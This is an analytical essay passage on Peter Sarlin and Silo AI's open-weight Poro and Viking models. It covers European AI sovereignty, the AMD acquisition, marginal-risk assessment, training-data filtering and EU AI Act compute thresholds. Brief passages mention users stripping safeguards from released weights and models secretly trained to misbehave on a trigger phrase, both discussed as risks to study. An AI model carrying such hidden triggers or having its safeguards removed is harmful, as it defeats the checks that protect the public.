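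The claim about Europe is weaker because Apache 2.0 lets companies anywhere use the models. Sarlin acknowledged this when he told VentureBeat they had value for "any company out there", European or not. US firms can also earn revenue from the models' use. Silo AI announced that Viking would be available through Google Cloud, and Sarlin praised Google's infrastructure in the announcement. A Danish company that runs Viking there pays Google for the computing.

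His later remarks also suggest that base models aren't the main problem. He told CBN that most of the value will go to whoever controls the end users and the products with AI in them. In early 2025 he told The Innovator that Europe lacks scalable digital products and companies that can build and scale them. If he is right, a successful European product built on Llama would keep more value in Europe than an excellent Finnish base model that nobody builds on. An open base model may make such a company cheaper to start, but the company would still need customers and capital.

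### The sale to AMD

A European base model offers some protection against dependence on foreign suppliers. When the programme began, Sarlin said in the University of Turku announcement that control over applications and their value requires "independent base models". An obvious objection is that Silo AI itself relied on US companies. It trained its models on chips from a US company, then sold itself to that company, and based its later Poro 2 models on Meta's Llama.

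The sale matters less for the models that were already public. AMD can't take back Poro 34B or Viking, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone who has the weights keep using and changing them. This is an advantage over closed models, whose European customers would have had no such protection if a US company had bought their supplier. But a downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones, so Europe's independence depends on who can train the next model, and AMD now owns the team that trained Poro and Viking.

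Sarlin told The Innovator that the sale was "a very deliberate decision". He said Silo AI didn't have to sell and wasn't looking for a buyer, but could create more value and help European companies more as part of AMD. It would keep its headquarters in Finland. He also said he had never intended Silo AI to be a fast-growing platform business. According to CBN, one reason the company focused on open models for specific industrial uses was that competing directly with OpenAI in general-purpose models would have been unwise.

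This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Europe lost its own OpenAI in the sale. It also makes the sovereignty argument less important, because companies that want the most capable general-purpose models would still have had to buy them from a US lab.

It is harder to say whether AMD has helped Silo AI do more for Europe. Sarlin told CBN that the company would stick to its roadmap for European language models, and AMD Silo AI later made a substantial contribution by co-leading OpenEuroLLM. Its own models, however, narrowed to two languages and came to depend on Meta's Llama. Adapting Llama was a sensible way to get good Finnish cheaply, but Sarlin had called for an independent base, and AMD could presumably have afforded one.

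Sarlin replied that AMD gives Europe an alternative to Nvidia for chips. When OpenEuroLLM received its first computing time on LUMI, he said the machine's AMD technology made Europe's infrastructure more diverse and resilient. He was an AMD executive at the time, but a second supplier does help if the first raises prices or runs short. It doesn't help against US export controls, because AMD and Nvidia are both American.

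Sarlin's best argument may be one he made in the same interview with The Innovator: US-owned companies in Paris keep talented researchers in the city, and some of them later leave to found companies such as Mistral AI. His own career since the sale of Silo AI fits this pattern. He has funded professorships in Finland and now chairs two new European companies. This is only one case, and he might have done much of it without selling to a US buyer, but at least some of the money and experience from Silo AI has stayed in Europe.

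The new companies may not continue his work on open models. QuTwo's investors include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Tech.eu reported, but the company doesn't appear to have publicly committed to releasing open models. NestAI's plans are unclear, and a company that works on defence has obvious reasons not to release its weights.

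## Whether releasing weights makes AI safer or more dangerous

"The most secure way forward is to actually go open source," Sarlin told VentureBeat in November 2023. He reasoned that people could then see how developers had built a model. Most critics of open weights worry instead about what a hostile user could do with a model after downloading it.

### Sarlin on risk and regulation

Sarlin discussed the dangers of AI most fully in his January 2024 interview with Rumberg. He didn't think existential risk was "a relevant discussion given the current state of technology", though he said nobody knew what later technology would be like. He described large language models as word-prediction tools, not a direct step towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work).

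He did see a significant risk in text that readers can't tell from human writing. He expected a very large amount of information of unknown accuracy and purpose, and thought this called for regulation.

Sarlin preferred rules for particular industries and uses. He argued that "AI" is a loose name for many techniques, so a law that regulates the technique has to define something experts can't agree on. He thought the EU's AI Act had started well with its rules for uses. But legislators had since added rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Poro), and he expected companies to find those hard to comply with. He didn't oppose regulation itself, and said companies could invest with more certainty once they knew the rules.

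Rules on how AI is used suit open models in one way, because after a release only the user knows what the model is for. But while a regulator can inspect a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis, it can't inspect an anonymous group that uses one to fill Finnish forums with propaganda, the kind of text Sarlin was worried about.

Later in 2024 his company was more impatient. Silo AI's *The EU elections, regulation and AI*, a post based on a newspaper op-ed by Sarlin, says that public debate tends to veer into "dystopian scenarios" such as uncontrolled superintelligence and AI destabilising democracy. The second example is an odd choice, since floods of text with a hidden purpose are one of the main ways AI might destabilise democracy. The post is mostly about whether regulation will slow down European software companies.

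In early 2025, The Innovator asked Sarlin what would make AI development responsible. He called for clear implementation of existing laws and hoped for simpler rules for growing companies. He also said that new open models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek were not a big surprise, since there was still plenty of room for innovation. He didn't discuss whether making such models public was a cause for concern.

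In his recent statements, Sarlin uses "open" in another sense. In a December 2025 article, Business Finland's *NestAI's develops physical AI for unmanned systems*, he said that building "open, modular and interoperable systems" would ensure security and technological sovereignty. In a June 2026 statement carried by EDR Magazine, he said such designs let the countries that operate a system keep control over how it develops. The Next Web's *Finland's NestAI is building the AI layer Europe's militaries want to own* (2026) interprets this as a procurement rule under which no single supplier decides what happens to the system. Armed forces can have such systems, and this control over them, without anyone publishing weights.

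Sarlin doesn't appear to have answered the misuse objection publicly, so his case on safety has to rest on arguments he made about other issues.

### What "secure" can mean

People call a model secure when outsiders can inspect it, when its users control it, or when it is hard to misuse. Releasing the weights helps with inspection and control but generally makes misuse easier.

Sarlin had inspection in mind in 2023, but nobody can read a model's weights the way anyone can read open-source code to find a flaw and propose a fix. An engineer can test how a model responds and measure what happens inside it, but can't reliably rule out that someone trained it to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. "Full visibility" would also require at least the training data and code, which Viking's developers never fully published.

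Having the weights is still much better for safety research than having no access. Researchers who hold them can run tests that a closed model's owner might forbid, and can repeat those tests on a version that the owner can't change. LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament*, from the non-profit that became Silo AI's partner, argues that open research is essential for developing and studying large models safely. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) reports that Mozilla published a similar statement in October 2023, in which dozens of signatories said that reducing the harms of AI requires openness and broad access. Both statements are persuasive about research, but neither settles whether the people who find problems will outnumber, or outpace, the people who exploit them.

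Control became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government ordered a suspension of exports of Anthropic's best models. Aidan Gomez called renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). He runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an alternative. Sarlin drew a similar lesson, speaking of concern about "owning and controlling the model layer in defence" (Nugent, 2026, *Peter Sarlin's NestAI wants to help Europe reduce reliance on foreign models*).

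A company could still use weights it had downloaded before such a ban, and by running them itself it would never have to send out confidential text. But it can get both benefits without a public release, because a supplier can give it the weights under contract. Public release mainly helps those who couldn't negotiate such a contract, including small firms, schools and most researchers.

In his 2025 talk, Pyysalo, Sarlin's partner at Turku, listed risks ranging from job losses and election interference to societal collapse and existential risk. He added that AI could become highly influential while only a few companies can build the leading models. Publicly releasing weights reduces this last danger by weakening those companies' power, at least while the released models are good enough to compete.

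### The case against release

Open weights give users control over a model, which protects dishonest users from the supplier as well as honest ones. The owner of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and repair a safeguard when someone gets round it. After a developer releases weights, it can't recall them or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards built into the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes these points but also recognises that open weights benefit research and people with few resources.

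A released model would be no easier to withdraw than open-source software. The security firm ThreatBook recently took one such tool, CyberStrikeAI, off the code-hosting site GitHub after attackers had used it to automate break-ins. But people had already copied the project more than 1,300 times, and independent copies remain online, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*.

Closed models also carry risks, since their safeguards sometimes fail and thieves may steal their weights. But the owner of a closed model can still act after discovering a mistake, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence before releasing weights than before launching a paid service.

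### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful account of what evidence is needed to judge a release. It proposes measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first specifies the threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the extra risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

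When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps, often the comparison with existing tools. The test doesn't always favour openness. They saw little added risk at the time from models that search for software flaws, but considerable added risk from fake intimate images, which open image models had made much easier to produce. Later that year, Tech Brew interviewed Bommasani for *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024), which listed such images and election interference among the dangers of open models.

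Sarlin's own example, text that passes for human writing, is a good case for trying the test on Poro. Someone who wanted to spread Finnish propaganda in early 2024 could hire writers or use GPT-4, which probably wrote better Finnish. Poro made this somewhat easier because nobody could monitor or ban its users, but it needed expensive hardware and further training before it would follow instructions reliably. Websites could look for coordinated accounts whichever model wrote the text. The added risk was therefore probably small. Poro was also a base model, so it had no trained-in refusals for anyone to remove.

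A weakness of the test is that its baseline shifts with each release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that the result added little to what existing open models could do. This was a more serious attempt to measure marginal risk than most developers have made. But if every developer compares its model with the last release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

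The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises such decisions because they rest on a shifting baseline and a company's internal rules, with no outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. It also cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that future open-weight models will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. A fixed limit on the capabilities allowed in any public model would solve the problem of the shifting baseline, but developers and governments would have to agree on the limit.

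### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a safeguard, a developer could instead try to avoid teaching the model dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, which added less than 1% to the computing required.

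The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 updates. Filtering held up against this more than ten times as well as earlier safeguards, which typically failed within a few dozen updates.

This is probably the best evidence that a developer can release weights and keep some protection in place. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a much stronger model might work out some of what the developer had left out. Filtering would be harder for hacking, because the dangerous skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

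Filtering training data also favours developers who train from scratch. The Finnish team could have filtered the data for Poro 34B and Viking, but when it built Poro 2 on Llama, it accepted whatever Meta's model had already learned. Outsiders can check a filter properly only if the developer discloses the data, so Sarlin's argument for visibility has some force here.

### Poro and the EU's threshold

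The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its power. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Poro 34B, with 34.2 billion weights and 1 trillion training tokens, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" when its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 50 times what Poro used.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOPs | Share of threshold |
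|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 34.2 billion | 1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Viking 33B | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

Apertus is a fully open model from Swiss research institutions. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* calls its scale unprecedented among such models, but it is still below the computing threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had passed that threshold by July 2024. So while Silo AI was releasing Viking, an open-weight model already existed that had been trained with almost a hundred times as much computing as the largest Viking model.

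The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Better data and methods let newer models do more with the same amount of computing, and a model trained mainly on biology may be more worrying than a larger one trained on news. The Act therefore lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act recognises the value of open source and grants it certain exemptions. According to *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter from the Open Source Initiative to the European Commission, the European Parliament added an exemption for AI systems that developers distribute free under a licence allowing anyone to use, study, modify and share them. This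 exemption doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses.

Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

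These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The exemptions appear unchanged. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act was mainly about other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

Sarlin had feared the rules for foundation models, but they require little of a model like Poro. They may require more of Viking. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a text model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOPs, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Unless Viking counts as pure research, someone will have to publish a summary of its training data by then, which would provide some of the visibility Sarlin promised.

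The exemption also depends on the licence. The Open Source Initiative wrote its letter because companies that mislabel their models could claim an exemption they don't qualify for. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use according to a company's number of users, as Llama's does. This probably makes little difference to the Poro 2 team. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and Poro 2 took about 1%.

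### The strongest open models of 2026

Sarlin's case holds up well for the models his company released, Poro and Viking, which were weaker than closed models that anyone could already pay to use. Nobody seems to have published tests of whether either model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they probably added little to what was already available.

The best open models are now much closer to the best closed ones. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Hugging Face's fall 2026 report puts them two to five months behind, at a tenth of the cost. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year. The two estimates use different methods, and Hugging Face has an interest in open models doing well, but a gap of months is plausible.

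When open models lag only briefly behind closed ones, a new open model adds less to what people can do if a closed one could already do the same in the summer. But the closed model came with monitoring and safeguards, and a short lag leaves defenders less time to repair software or prepare in other ways before an open equivalent appears. Restrictions on closed models also lose much of their effect. If a government blocks exports of a model, foreign customers need only wait until someone publishes weights of similar strength. Both European companies and the people the restriction was meant to stop would welcome that.

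*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release more of a model as they show that it is safe, and restrict access when there are credible threats of misuse. This seems more sensible than applying the same rule to Poro and to models many times as powerful. It would be hard to enforce, though, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and if one developer withholds a model, another may soon release an equivalent.

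Sarlin's 2024 judgement was about the technology of the time. To extend it to the strongest open models of 2026, he would need evidence of what they can do once users have removed the safeguards, and of how much that adds to what people can already do with closed models and older open ones. Full visibility would help researchers collect that evidence, but it isn't a substitute for it.
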